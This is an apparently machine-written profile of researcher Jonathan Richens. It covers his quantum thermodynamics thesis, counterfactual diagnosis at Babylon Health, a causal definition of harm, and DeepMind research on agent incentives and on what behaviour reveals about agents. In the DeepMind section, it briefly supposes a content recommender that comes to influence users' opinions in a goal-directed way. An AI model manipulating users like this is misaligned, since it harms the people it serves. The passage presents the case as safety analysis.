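# Jonathan Richens: from quantum physics to causal AI research at Google DeepMind

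## Education and research in quantum physics

Jonathan Richens is a researcher at Google DeepMind who studies causality and what an AI agent must know about the world to act well in it. He trained in physics, and Imperial College London awarded him a PhD in June 2019 for a thesis on quantum theory and thermodynamics. By August 2020 he was at Babylon Health, a London digital-health company. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) treats diagnosis as a causal problem. He was still at Babylon in September 2021, when he took part in *Causality in digital medicine* (2021), a group interview in Nature Communications. He later moved to Google DeepMind. ML Anthology's index page *Richens, Jonathan* lists six machine-learning papers from 2022 to 2025, most of them about agents.

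### Degrees and thesis

An undated tutoring profile, Bonas MacFarlane's *Jon Richens*, lists an MSc in theoretical physics and an MRes in quantum physics, both from Imperial, and a PhD at University College London (UCL). However, Imperial's record for the thesis, *The role of reversibility in quantum thermodynamics and the foundations of quantum theory*, names Imperial as the awarding institution. The record lists the date as November 2018 and the advisors as Lluis Masanes and Terry Rudolph.

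The affiliations on the physics papers probably explain the mismatch. In 2016 and 2017 Richens listed both the Controlled Quantum Dynamics (CQD) theory group at Imperial and the physics department at UCL, while Masanes listed only UCL. Richens was therefore an Imperial student doing much of the work with an advisor at UCL, and a short profile could easily name UCL. In an Imperial news item, *CQD students paper on Quantum Entanglement*, Toora counts him among Imperial's students.

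### What a classical limit implies

Quantum systems stop looking quantum through a process called decoherence. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Its state can be written as a two-by-two table, the density matrix, with 1/2 in all four cells. The two diagonal cells are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. The other two hold the coherence, which makes interference possible. If the qubit interacts with stray light or air that nobody tracks, the off-diagonal cells go to zero, leaving only equal probabilities of 0 and 1, as in a fair coin toss. In symbols, decoherence turns a state ρ into D(ρ) = Σᵢ ⟨i|ρ|i⟩ |i⟩⟨i|, where i runs over the classical alternatives.

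Most research on decoherence is about how the classical world emerges from the quantum one. Richens reversed this approach, as he told Phys.org in *Entanglement is an inevitable feature of reality* (2017), "to see how the classical world shapes the quantum". He considered what else a scientist who had never heard of quantum theory could work out, knowing only that classical physics is incomplete and that its replacement must reduce to classical physics in some limit.

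Richens, Selby and Al-Safi (2017) argue in *Entanglement is necessary for emergent classicality in all physical theories* that any theory that supersedes classical theory, and recovers it through decoherence, must have entangled states. A state of two systems is entangled if no probabilistic mixture of separately prepared pairs reproduces it. They use a framework broad enough for any theory that predicts the outcomes of experiments, and carry the main features of quantum decoherence over to it. Decoherence must be physically possible, have the same effect done twice as done once, and never leave an observer with more information than before. It must also recover all of classical probability theory, including reversible operations on pairs of systems.

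The proof is by contradiction and starts with a theory that has a classical limit but no entangled states. For each classical state of a system, there is a set of states that decohere to it. These sets do not overlap. They all have the same shape, because classical theory can reversibly switch any state to any other and the larger theory must be able to do the same. The larger theory must also have reversible counterparts of classical gates that act on two systems, such as the controlled-NOT, which flips one bit only if the other is 1. Without entanglement, this is possible only if every state of the system is a mixture of states from the separate sets. The system then splits into an ordinary classical part and a non-classical part, and "decoherence" amounts to discarding the non-classical part.

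The assumption fails for a qubit, whose equal superposition of 0 and 1 is not a mixture of the two. When a qubit in that superposition controls a controlled-NOT gate and the target qubit starts at 0, the two qubits become entangled.

Richens and his coauthors first approached this result through reversibility. Richens and Al-Safi (2015), in *Reversibility and the structure of the local state space*, showed that reversible operations strongly constrain the states a theory can have. Richens, Selby and Al-Safi (2016), in *Entanglement is an inevitable feature of any non-classical theory*, then argued that non-classical systems cannot interact reversibly without entanglement. The 2017 version starts from the classical limit instead. In it, Richens and his coauthors credit their reviewers with prompting the new ideas, and thank Fabio Costa and Magdalena Zych for finding a flaw in the proof of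 an earlier version.

The 2017 theorem accounts for entanglement but not for Bell non-locality, the experimentally testable conflict between quantum correlations and local realism. Richens and colleagues point out that a toy theory by the physicist Robert Spekkens contains entangled states but no such conflict. Richens named deriving Bell non-locality from a classical limit as a goal for later work. *Classicality without local discriminability* (2020) presents a theory that is classical by the paper's criterion but has entangled states, so by that criterion entanglement alone is a poor test of whether a theory is non-classical. The theory violates local discriminability, the principle that measurements on the separate parts are enough to tell two joint states apart. It does not contradict the 2017 theorem, which shows that non-classicality implies entanglement but not the converse, and which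 uses a definition of classical theories that excludes entanglement.

The thesis next considers whether quantum theory might be a limit of a deeper theory, just as classical physics is a limit of quantum theory. Quantum theory would emerge from the deeper theory through an analogous process called hyperdecoherence. Lee and Selby (2017), in *A no-go theorem for theories that decohere to quantum mechanics*, proved that no such deeper theory can satisfy both causality and purification. Causality means that later choices of measurement do not affect earlier experiments. Purification means that any missing information about a system can be traced to a larger system in a fully specified state, in an essentially unique way. Richens reaches a related conclusion in the thesis, that any theory hyperdecohering to quantum theory must violate tomographic locality (in effect, local discriminability), reversibility,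 causality or purity.

Hefford and Wilson (2025) propose a candidate of this kind in *Decoherence to quantum theory from a causally-indefinite post-quantum theory*. The theory's basic objects are whole quantum processes, each with an input and an output, and the order of cause and effect need not be fixed. Their hyperdecoherence map feeds pure noise into the input and leaves the output unchanged, so only an ordinary quantum state remains. The theory violates causality, and one mixed state can have several unrelated purifications. Hefford and Wilson regard the failure of unique purification as the essential one. They do not insist that nature works this way, and suggest that the accepted conditions for hyperdecoherence may instead be too weak and need repair.

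### A second law for small machines

The other half of the thesis is about heat and work. For a system in contact with a heat bath at temperature T, the second law limits the average work anyone can extract to the drop in the Helmholtz free energy, F = U − TS, where U is the system's average energy and S is its entropy. Erasing a random bit requires work instead. If the two values of the bit have the same energy, resetting it to 0 leaves U unchanged and lowers S by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This raises F by kT ln 2, so the reset requires at least that much work, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature (300 kelvin).

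That figure rests on two idealisations. It is an average over many runs, and it assumes an infinitely large bath. Richens and Masanes (2016), in *Work extraction from quantum systems with bounded fluctuations in work*, removed the first. (The preprint had a different title, *From single-shot to general work extraction with bounded fluctuations in work*.)

A procedure that resets the bit correctly in 99 runs out of 100 uses at least 2.64 × 10⁻²¹ joules on average, slightly less than a perfect reset needs. According to the formula that Richens and Masanes derive for single runs, at this minimum each of the 99 successful runs uses 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while the failed run releases about 16 × 10⁻²¹ joules, several times as much. As the reset becomes more reliable, the average barely changes, but the energy released in the rare failed run grows without limit.

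A machine made of a few atoms may not survive such a kick. Richens and Masanes therefore allow only procedures in which the work w of every run stays within a distance c of its average, |w − ⟨w⟩| ≤ c, and calculate the best average under that restriction. With c = 0, every run requires 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the value given by single-shot thermodynamics, which permits no fluctuations. Once c reaches about 19 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the restriction has no effect, and the average work is the 2.64 × 10⁻²¹ joules that follows from the Helmholtz free energy. Between these values of c, the average work falls gradually from the first figure to the second. The single-shot and Helmholtz free energies are thus the two limits of one free energy with an adjustable c.

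To extract more work than the single-shot amount, a machine must tolerate fluctuations larger than the extra work. Richens and Masanes also apply the restriction on fluctuations to an engine made of one qubit with energy gap E. As the ratio of the hot temperature to the cold one grows without limit, the standard efficiency limit approaches 1, but this engine's efficiency cannot exceed 1 − E/(2(2c + E)), which is five sixths when c equals E. *Zero-Fluctuation Quantum Work Extraction* (2024) uses many copies of a system instead of one. It shows that, with enough copies, work can always be extracted without fluctuations if the ratios between the energy levels are rational. Otherwise, the fluctuations can still be made arbitrarily small.

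The second idealisation is the subject of Richens, Alhambra and Masanes (2017), in *Finite-bath corrections to the second law of thermodynamics*. Erasure pushes heat into the bath, and a finite bath warms up as it absorbs that heat, which makes the rest of the job more expensive. For a bath with heat capacity C, the average work obeys

⟨W⟩ ≤ −ΔF − (T/2C)(ΔS)²,

where ΔF and ΔS are the changes in the system's free energy and entropy. The last term vanishes as C grows. For a perfect erasure with a bath of heat capacity 100k, roughly that of thirty atoms in a solid, the surcharge is about 0.35 per cent, or 10⁻²³ joules. The blank bit, used afterwards as a source of work, yields slightly less than kT ln 2. A round trip therefore loses energy even if both halves are as efficient as physics allows, and Richens and colleagues conclude that true thermodynamic reversibility requires an infinite bath.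 When the prepared state is not perfectly pure, a further term enters: the variance of −log P, the "surprise" of each outcome. The same quantity appears in the part of information theory that deals with finite messages.

The correction's main advantage over earlier ones is that it depends only on the bath's temperature and heat capacity. An earlier bound used the number of quantum states available to the bath. That number is infinite for a box of air, so the bound gives no correction there, even though the air's heat capacity is finite. Others doubt that the second law needed a correction. *Clausius Inequality for Finite Baths Reveals Universal Efficiency Improvements* (2020) traces a version of the law that is adequate for finite baths to Rudolf Clausius's 1865 paper.

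### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Richens has not publicly presented his AI work as an outgrowth of his physics. An undated speaker biography from Imperial College London mentions his move into machine learning without giving a reason. The visible link between the two fields is Ciarán Lee, who is thanked for discussions in the entanglement paper and later co-wrote the diagnosis paper. Richens's subject changed to causality, and all his later work relies on three kinds of question, which the example of a snowy commute can illustrate.

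Suppose it snows on one day in ten. A commuter wears a heavy coat on 90 per cent of snowy days and 20 per cent of other days. A signal fault delays the train on 5 per cent of days, whatever the weather, and snow independently delays it on 60 per cent of snowy days. This is a small causal model, a diagram that shows which variables influence which, with probabilities. It predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. Arrows run from snow to the coat and the train, and from the signal to the train, but not from the coat to the train.

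An associative question uses only correlations, such as how often the train is late on days when the commuter wears the coat. It is late on 24 per cent of those days, because the coat is a sign of snow. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as in do(coat = on), where the commuter wears the coat every day regardless of the weather. The train would then be late on about 11 per cent of days, exactly as often as it is now. Someone who mistook the 24 per cent for an effect of the coat would expect fewer delays if the commuter left it at home.

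A counterfactual is about one particular case that has already happened. If it snowed today and the train was late, one counterfactual question is whether the train would have been late without the snow. It would have been late only if the signal had also failed, and the chance of that, given the snow and the delay, is about 8 per cent. This is higher than the 5 per cent chance of a delay on snow-free days in general, because today's delay is some evidence of a signal fault.

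## Babylon Health: diagnosis and harm as causal questions

Babylon Health's best-known product was a symptom checker, a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and recommended a next step. Its medical knowledge came mostly from human experts rather than from patterns in patient data, as Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* explained in 2019. Richens worked there with Saurabh Johri, the company's chief scientist, and Ciarán Lee, who also had a post at UCL. In their 2020 paper, they argue that a diagnosis should name the disease that is causing the symptoms, which may not be the one most strongly correlated with them.

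### Two scores for a diagnosis

Diagnostic algorithms usually rank diseases by the posterior probability P(D | E), the chance that the patient has disease D given the evidence E. Richens and colleagues object that a patient may well have a disease that is unrelated to the symptoms. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, so it gets a high probability, but it is unlikely to be the cause of these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina.

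They want a score that rises in proportion to the posterior, is zero for any disease that cannot cause the patient's symptoms, and favours diseases that explain more of them. The posterior meets only the first condition. Two counterfactual scores meet all three:

- Expected disablement is the number of the patient's symptoms that one would expect to disappear if someone cured the disease and changed nothing else.
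- Expected sufficiency is the number that one would expect to remain if someone removed every other possible cause of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of patients like the smoker have emphysema and 5 per cent have angina, independently of each other. Emphysema never causes chest pain, while angina causes it in 80 per cent of those who have it. Other causes produce chest pain in 10 per cent of all these patients. Among patients with chest pain, 40 per cent have emphysema and 30 per cent have angina, so an associative algorithm ranks emphysema first. Both counterfactual scores for emphysema are zero. For angina, the expected sufficiency is 0.29, which is the chance that angina is producing the pain. The expected disablement is slightly lower, at 0.26, because a few patients have a second cause of pain that would remain if their angina were cured.

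Patient data alone are not enough to calculate these scores, because a record of someone with angina and chest pain does not show whether the pain would have gone away without the angina. Richens and his coauthors therefore use noisy-OR, a common assumption in medical modelling. Under this assumption, each disease has its own independent chance of triggering a symptom, one trigger is enough, and no disease suppresses a symptom. The researchers then join two copies of the model, one for the actual patient and one for the same patient after a hypothetical cure. The copies share random factors, so they differ only in the cure and its effects.

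### The test against 44 doctors

A separate panel of doctors wrote 1,671 vignettes, short descriptions of patients whose disease the panel knew. The 44 doctors in the test each diagnosed at least 50 vignettes, and 159 on average. They could list as many diseases as they liked, and an answer counted as correct if the true disease was on the list. The algorithms had to return a list of the same length as the doctor's. Both algorithms used the same disease model and differed only in how they ranked the diseases.

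The doctors were right in 71.4 per cent of cases on average. The associative algorithm scored 72.5 per cent, placing it in the top 48 per cent of the doctors, and the counterfactual algorithm scored 77.3 per cent, placing it in the top 25 per cent. The two counterfactual measures gave almost identical results.

For the first disease on the list, the counterfactual algorithm was only 2.5 per cent more accurate than the associative algorithm. With lists of more than five diseases, it made about 30 per cent fewer errors. It ranked the true disease higher than the associative algorithm did in 15 per cent of vignettes about very common diseases, 29 per cent of those about rare ones and 33 per cent of those about very rare ones. One would expect this if the associative algorithm had been ranking common but irrelevant diseases above rare ones.

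The publicity presented the result more boldly than the paper did. Lovell, in *Babylon study finds new AI with ‘imagination’ is more effective than GPs*, reported that the AI had scored higher than 70 per cent of GPs. This is correct, since the algorithm beat 32 of the 44 doctors and tied with one. (The paper's text gives the number of doctors who beat it as 12, which would make 45 in total, but its table implies 11.) However, the algorithm's score was at least as high as the doctor's with 95 per cent statistical confidence in only 20 of the 44 comparisons. Richens's statement in the article limits the claim to written test cases, but the headline omits this limit. Lovell also reported that the new algorithm was not yet in Babylon's public app.

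Richens and his coauthors used written vignettes instead of health records because records contain doctors' mistakes, which makes the true disease hard to establish. They also say that the panel wrote the vignettes independently of the model's assumptions, and the doctors received free-text notes that the algorithms did not. Still, a vignette describes a disease according to medical knowledge, and the model encodes much the same knowledge, which real patients fit less neatly. The model came from Babylon, but *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019), the preprint of the paper, states that it was not the one the company then used for diagnosis and triage. These doubts affect the comparison with doctors more than the comparison between the two algorithms, because both algorithms used the same model and vignettes.

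The paper originally declared no competing interests. In *Author Correction* (2021), Richens, Lee and Johri corrected this to say they were all Babylon employees, and made the code and most of the data public. Six months earlier, *Publisher Correction* (2020) had disclosed that the paper's source data file was changed shortly after publication to remove sensitive intellectual property.

Babylon already had a reputation for overclaiming. In June 2018 it announced that its AI could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors, based on a company study with seven doctors. According to Undark, three medical bodies questioned the claim, and a critique in The Lancet found no convincing evidence that the symptom checker would outperform doctors in any realistic situation. At the end of 2019 there was still no randomised trial of the symptom checker. Babylon listed in New York in 2021 and collapsed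 in 2023, when its American business closed and eMed bought its British one.

In the 2021 interview *Causality in digital medicine*, Richens called non-causal approaches "totally appropriate for many tasks" and said that they fail when people misapply them to causal ones. One of his examples is a set of algorithms that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The algorithms learned that asthma protects against death, because hospitals had treated asthmatics more aggressively and more of them had survived. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but it would be dangerous as a guide to who needs it. Similarly, health systems often give extra help to the patients at highest risk because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that these patients will benefit most. Richens also acknowledged that causal methods need more domain knowledge and more validation.

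Richens also co-wrote *Learning medical triage from clinicians using deep Q-learning* (2020), which describes a system trained on doctors' decisions about how urgently patients in written cases needed care.

### Harm as a comparison

Richens was at DeepMind by the time he published *Counterfactual harm* (2022) with Rory Beard of Comind and Daniel Thompson of Babylon. The paper starts from the definition of harm most widely accepted among philosophers, that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. It turns this definition into a quantity that an algorithm can calculate.

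Their main example is a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment A saves 60 per cent of those who would have died and hurts nobody. Treatment B saves all of them, but causes a fatal allergic reaction in a random 20 per cent of everyone who takes it. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
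| Recover, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but B harms 10 per cent of patients and A harms none. The other 10 per cent who die under B would have died of the disease anyway.

In general, the harm done by an action a in context x with outcome y is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

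where the sum runs over y*, the outcomes that might have followed from a default action ā, and U measures how good a result is for the person. The maximum ensures that only losses count. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, so that only gains count.

The default action depends on the question. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, the natural default is no gift, so she has not harmed him. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, so she has harmed him by not doing so.

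Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. In the example this is 30 − 0 for A and 40 − 10 for B, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer A. Richens and colleagues therefore propose that it maximise

V = U − λh,

where λ sets how much the agent dislikes causing harm. With λ = 1 and a recovery worth 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7.

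Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Suppose an AI assistant manages an investment of Alice's with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can scale the investment up to twentyfold, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It either scales the investment or cancels it, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never cancels. It makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by twenty, so harm aversion protects Alice only if λ is high enough.

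### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and his coauthors prove that designers cannot always avoid the need for counterfactuals by giving deaths under treatment B a larger penalty. Such an objective is still factual, in their terms, because it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For every factual objective, there is some distributional shift after which maximising it can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions. The theorem requires at least two options besides the default, and a person whose preferences depend at least partly on outcomes.

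For example, suppose the penalty makes the agent choose treatment A over treatment B. If the treatments then swapped mechanisms, so that A caused the allergic reactions and B was harmless, both recovery rates would still be 80 per cent. Retraining would therefore change nothing, and the agent would still choose A, which would now harm 10 per cent of patients.

The theorem shows that such a shift exists, but not that it is likely. In the same example, the harm-averse agent can switch to B only if it knows that the mechanisms have changed, which it could not learn from recovery rates. Even in the original example, recovery rates do not determine how much harm B does. B would harm nobody if the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, but 20 per cent of patients if it affected only those who would otherwise have recovered. Richens and his coauthors assume that the agent knows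 the causal model, and offer upper bounds on the harm for cases where it does not.

They apply the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility is the reduction in symptoms and the default is a dose of zero, so harm means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug. It does not include side effects. The most effective dose is 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose can halve the expected harm with a 0.2 per cent loss of effect, or cut it by 90 per cent with a 2 per cent loss. These figures come from a model and are an illustration, not dosing advice.

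### The dispute over the definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes the main rival definition of harm. The research was prompted by a talk Richens gave on harm, which one of the three heard. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it is an actual cause of an outcome worse than a default level of utility, and some alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome. The test for an actual cause is to consider what would have happened under the alternative while holding chosen facts as they really were.

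This matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In one of their cases, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so the formula for h gives zero harm, although most people would say the drone harmed them. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees. Under that assumption, the refugees would have survived without the bomb, so the bombing counts as harming them.

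Richens and his coauthors reach the same verdict in such cases by a different method. They calculate a path-specific harm, which excludes any effect the action has by changing what the second attacker does. Beckers and colleagues object that the theory has no rule for when to use this version. The reply is that "did this harm him?" can refer to either the direct harm or the total harm, and the person asking has to choose.

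Richens and his coauthors respond with their own example. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The rival definition allows one to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so under that definition the officer harmed the soldier by staying put. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so the formula for h gives zero.

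The refugees and the soldier would both have died anyway, but intuitively only the bombing is a harm. Both cases count as harm under the rival definition, and neither does under the formula for total harm. Richens's approach can match intuition in both cases, but only because the analyst picks the kind of harm to suit each one. Beckers and colleagues also leave the default utility to judgement, and they regard disagreement about it as a feature of their definition.

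The two sides also disagree about the treatments. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die under treatment A, 16 would have lived under B. The rival measure of harm compares an action with the best alternative for each patient, so A counts as harmful. Richens and his coauthors reply that medicine normally compares a treatment with no treatment or a placebo. They add that searching every alternative and every set of fixed facts is practical only for small models, and impossible for a continuous choice such as a drug dose.

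Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object in *Counterfactual Harm* that comparisons of harm can form a cycle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. They prefer to define harm as a fall in expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking.

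That definition cannot tell treatment A from treatment B, which is why counterfactuals were introduced. Sawant and Stensrud's circle also depends on counting the patients who are worse off, without weighing how much they lose, and on changing the baseline between comparisons. The objective V weighs losses by size and, with one fixed default, gives every treatment a single score, so its rankings cannot be circular, although they can change if the default changes.

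Researchers have taken up both approaches. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) adapts the counterfactual approach to software that narrows an expert's options, and counts harm only where the expert would have been right without the software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) recommends a default-utility definition as a starting point for safety specifications.

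## Google DeepMind: collaborators, research on agency and present role

Richens moved from Babylon to DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) between the September 2021 interview and August 2022, when *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) listed him as a co-author based at DeepMind. Tom Everitt, a DeepMind researcher and another co-author of the paper, has worked with him on most of the research below.

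### The Causal Incentives Working Group

Everitt is the contact for the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members use causal models to study what AI agents have reason to do, aiming to design safe and fair systems. The earliest dated paper on the group's list, from 2019, is by Everitt and three others. A slide by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, shows 13 members. More than half were at Oxford or Imperial, and only Richens and Everitt were from Google DeepMind. The group's list includes three of Richens's papers, including the one on counterfactual harm.

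In 2023 Richens also co-wrote several posts in the Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series published on AI safety research forums. In a post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain how to work out an agent's incentives from a causal graph. Their example is Mr Jones, who wants green grass and has to decide whether to turn on his sprinkler. He can check the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived. The forecast is useful to him because it carries information about the weather, which affects the grass, but the newspaper's arrival isn't useful for this decision.

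Mr Jones would also gain from controlling the weather, but his decision has no effect on it, so he has no reason to choose an action to influence it. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" only over variables that lie on a path of arrows from its decision to its goal. This matters for safety because the path might run through something the agent should leave alone, such as a user's opinions. The graph shows whether an incentive exists but not how strong it is, and the analysis becomes harder with several decisions or agents.

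### The dispute over common causes

This method needs a causal graph that describes the system. Another post in the series, also co-written by Richens, said that such a graph always exists, because all statistical correlations ultimately come from causal influences. It relied on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. A commenter objected that two copies of the same program could run on opposite sides of the universe and produce the same output, with no causal influence between them.

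Richens replied that these outputs are not correlated in the statistical sense. Two variables A and B are correlated if P(A, B) differs from P(A)P(B) over many independent runs. A deterministic program produces the same output every time, so both quantities equal 1. Programs with random outputs can be correlated, but only if they share a source of randomness, which is then their common cause.

The commenter then imagined that both programs print the binary digits of pi. For someone who does not know the next digit, the probability that each program prints 0 is 1/2. The probability that both print 0 is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the outputs were independent, because the programs always print the same digit. Probability here describes a state of belief, which the commenter considered the relevant meaning for AI alignment, where researchers want to represent what an agent believes.

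Richens answered that successive digits of pi are not independent samples from one distribution. He suggested a cleaner case, in which both programs read out the same stored string of random bits. Their outputs would be perfectly correlated, but someone would have to produce the strings by tossing a coin repeatedly and sending the results to both programs. The commenter pointed out that two identical strings could also arise independently. Richens agreed that this can happen with short strings, but said the probability falls to zero as the strings get longer.

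Richens's argument works for randomness in the world. Even with pi, if someone picks a digit position at random and asks both programs for that digit, the answers are correlated and the choice of position is the common cause. But the argument does not cover a person's uncertainty about what a fixed calculation will produce. The commenter eventually accepted the claim for a narrower meaning of "statistical" than the usual one. Neither raised Bell non-locality, which no local common cause can explain.

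### A test for agents

An analyst who draws a causal graph also has to know which variables are an agent's decisions. Kenton and his co-authors propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition, based on how well a goal summarises a system's behaviour, could wrongly count the rock as an agent.

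Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it goes right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 per cent if it goes left.

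An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The mouse's choice counts as a decision if the mouse starts going left, but would not have adapted if its choice made no difference. The mouse would also change direction if the ice made it slide the wrong way most of the time. To test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a means to the cheese.

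A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts. Kenton and his co-authors take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

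They also use the test to re-examine a proposal by Everitt and others for a safer content recommender, which would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. In the original graph, the recommender had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The system could then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Everitt probably had a different kind of user model in mind, but the original graph is the same for both kinds.

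Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions, including that the agents choose optimally and know about every change, and that the experimenter can alter every part of the system. These conditions are demanding for a real AI system, and the paper applies the procedure only to worked examples. The procedure also wrongly treats a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent, and it can miss an agent whose decision affects its own goal only through another agent's reaction.

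The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the model omits the real goal, the procedure labels that goal's direct causes as goals instead.

### Agency and frames of reference

Richens later joined a group led by David Abel, also at Google DeepMind, that made this dependence its main claim. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one must choose a frame of reference before judging whether a system is an agent. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

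The boundary of a person with a stick, for example, may or may not include the stick. For the source of action, Abel and his co-authors cite *Discovering Agents* and its point about the choice of variables. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. An observer therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed policy responds to what it observes but never changes, so whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change.

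Both papers treat agency as relative to a frame. In the 2022 paper, whether a thermostat counts as an agent changes when the boundary expands to include its designers. Once an analyst has chosen the variables, though, the paper's test gives a definite answer that others can check by experiment. The 2025 paper is a philosophical argument and does not formally define a frame or offer a proof. It calls the choice of frame arbitrary, but having to choose does not make every choice equally good. Abel and his co-authors leave open how to choose, and suggest that one principle might be to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains a system.

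Richens also contributed to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which compares how far an agent's observations shape its actions (plasticity) with how far its actions shape what it observes (empowerment). It proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment and that an agent's own plasticity and empowerment can be in tension.

### What behaviour reveals about an agent

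An agent's past behaviour may not show what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer about what it will do. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, which predicts how the environment will change after each action, and chooses the action that this model rates best. They also assume that the model is correct about the effects of every action in the training environment. The observer sees these effects but not the model.

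Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Within that group, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 works for half. The AI is then used for patients who take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in that range.

The observer knows how the original 40 per cent respond, but not how the other 60 per cent would respond if their blood pressure were changed. Treatment 1 could therefore work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 per cent. In the AI's world model, the advantage of treatment 1 could range from −40 to +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other,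 the figures are 40 and 80 per cent, so the AI would choose treatment 0.

An observer can predict the AI's choice when the new conditions were common in training. If 90 per cent of the training patients had been in that blood-pressure range, with the same success rates, treatment 1 would work for at least 90 per cent of those patients and treatment 0 for at most 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the possibilities.

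Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions), the range in the original example grows to between −55 and +88 points. If the AI is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, no amount of training data rules out either treatment.

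The results also apply to the AI's beliefs about harm and fairness. In the training environment, the AI could believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40 per cent of patients. A decision is fair, in the sense used here, if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, because any behaviour is compatible with that belief.

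The paper's main text contains no experiments, and the limits it derives are worst cases. They allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange, but a real training method may favour some models over others. An observer who knows something about the causal structure can also make tighter predictions. Bellot and colleagues conclude that safety research should aim to design world models or work out what they contain, because behaviour alone often reveals too little.

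### Measuring goal-directedness

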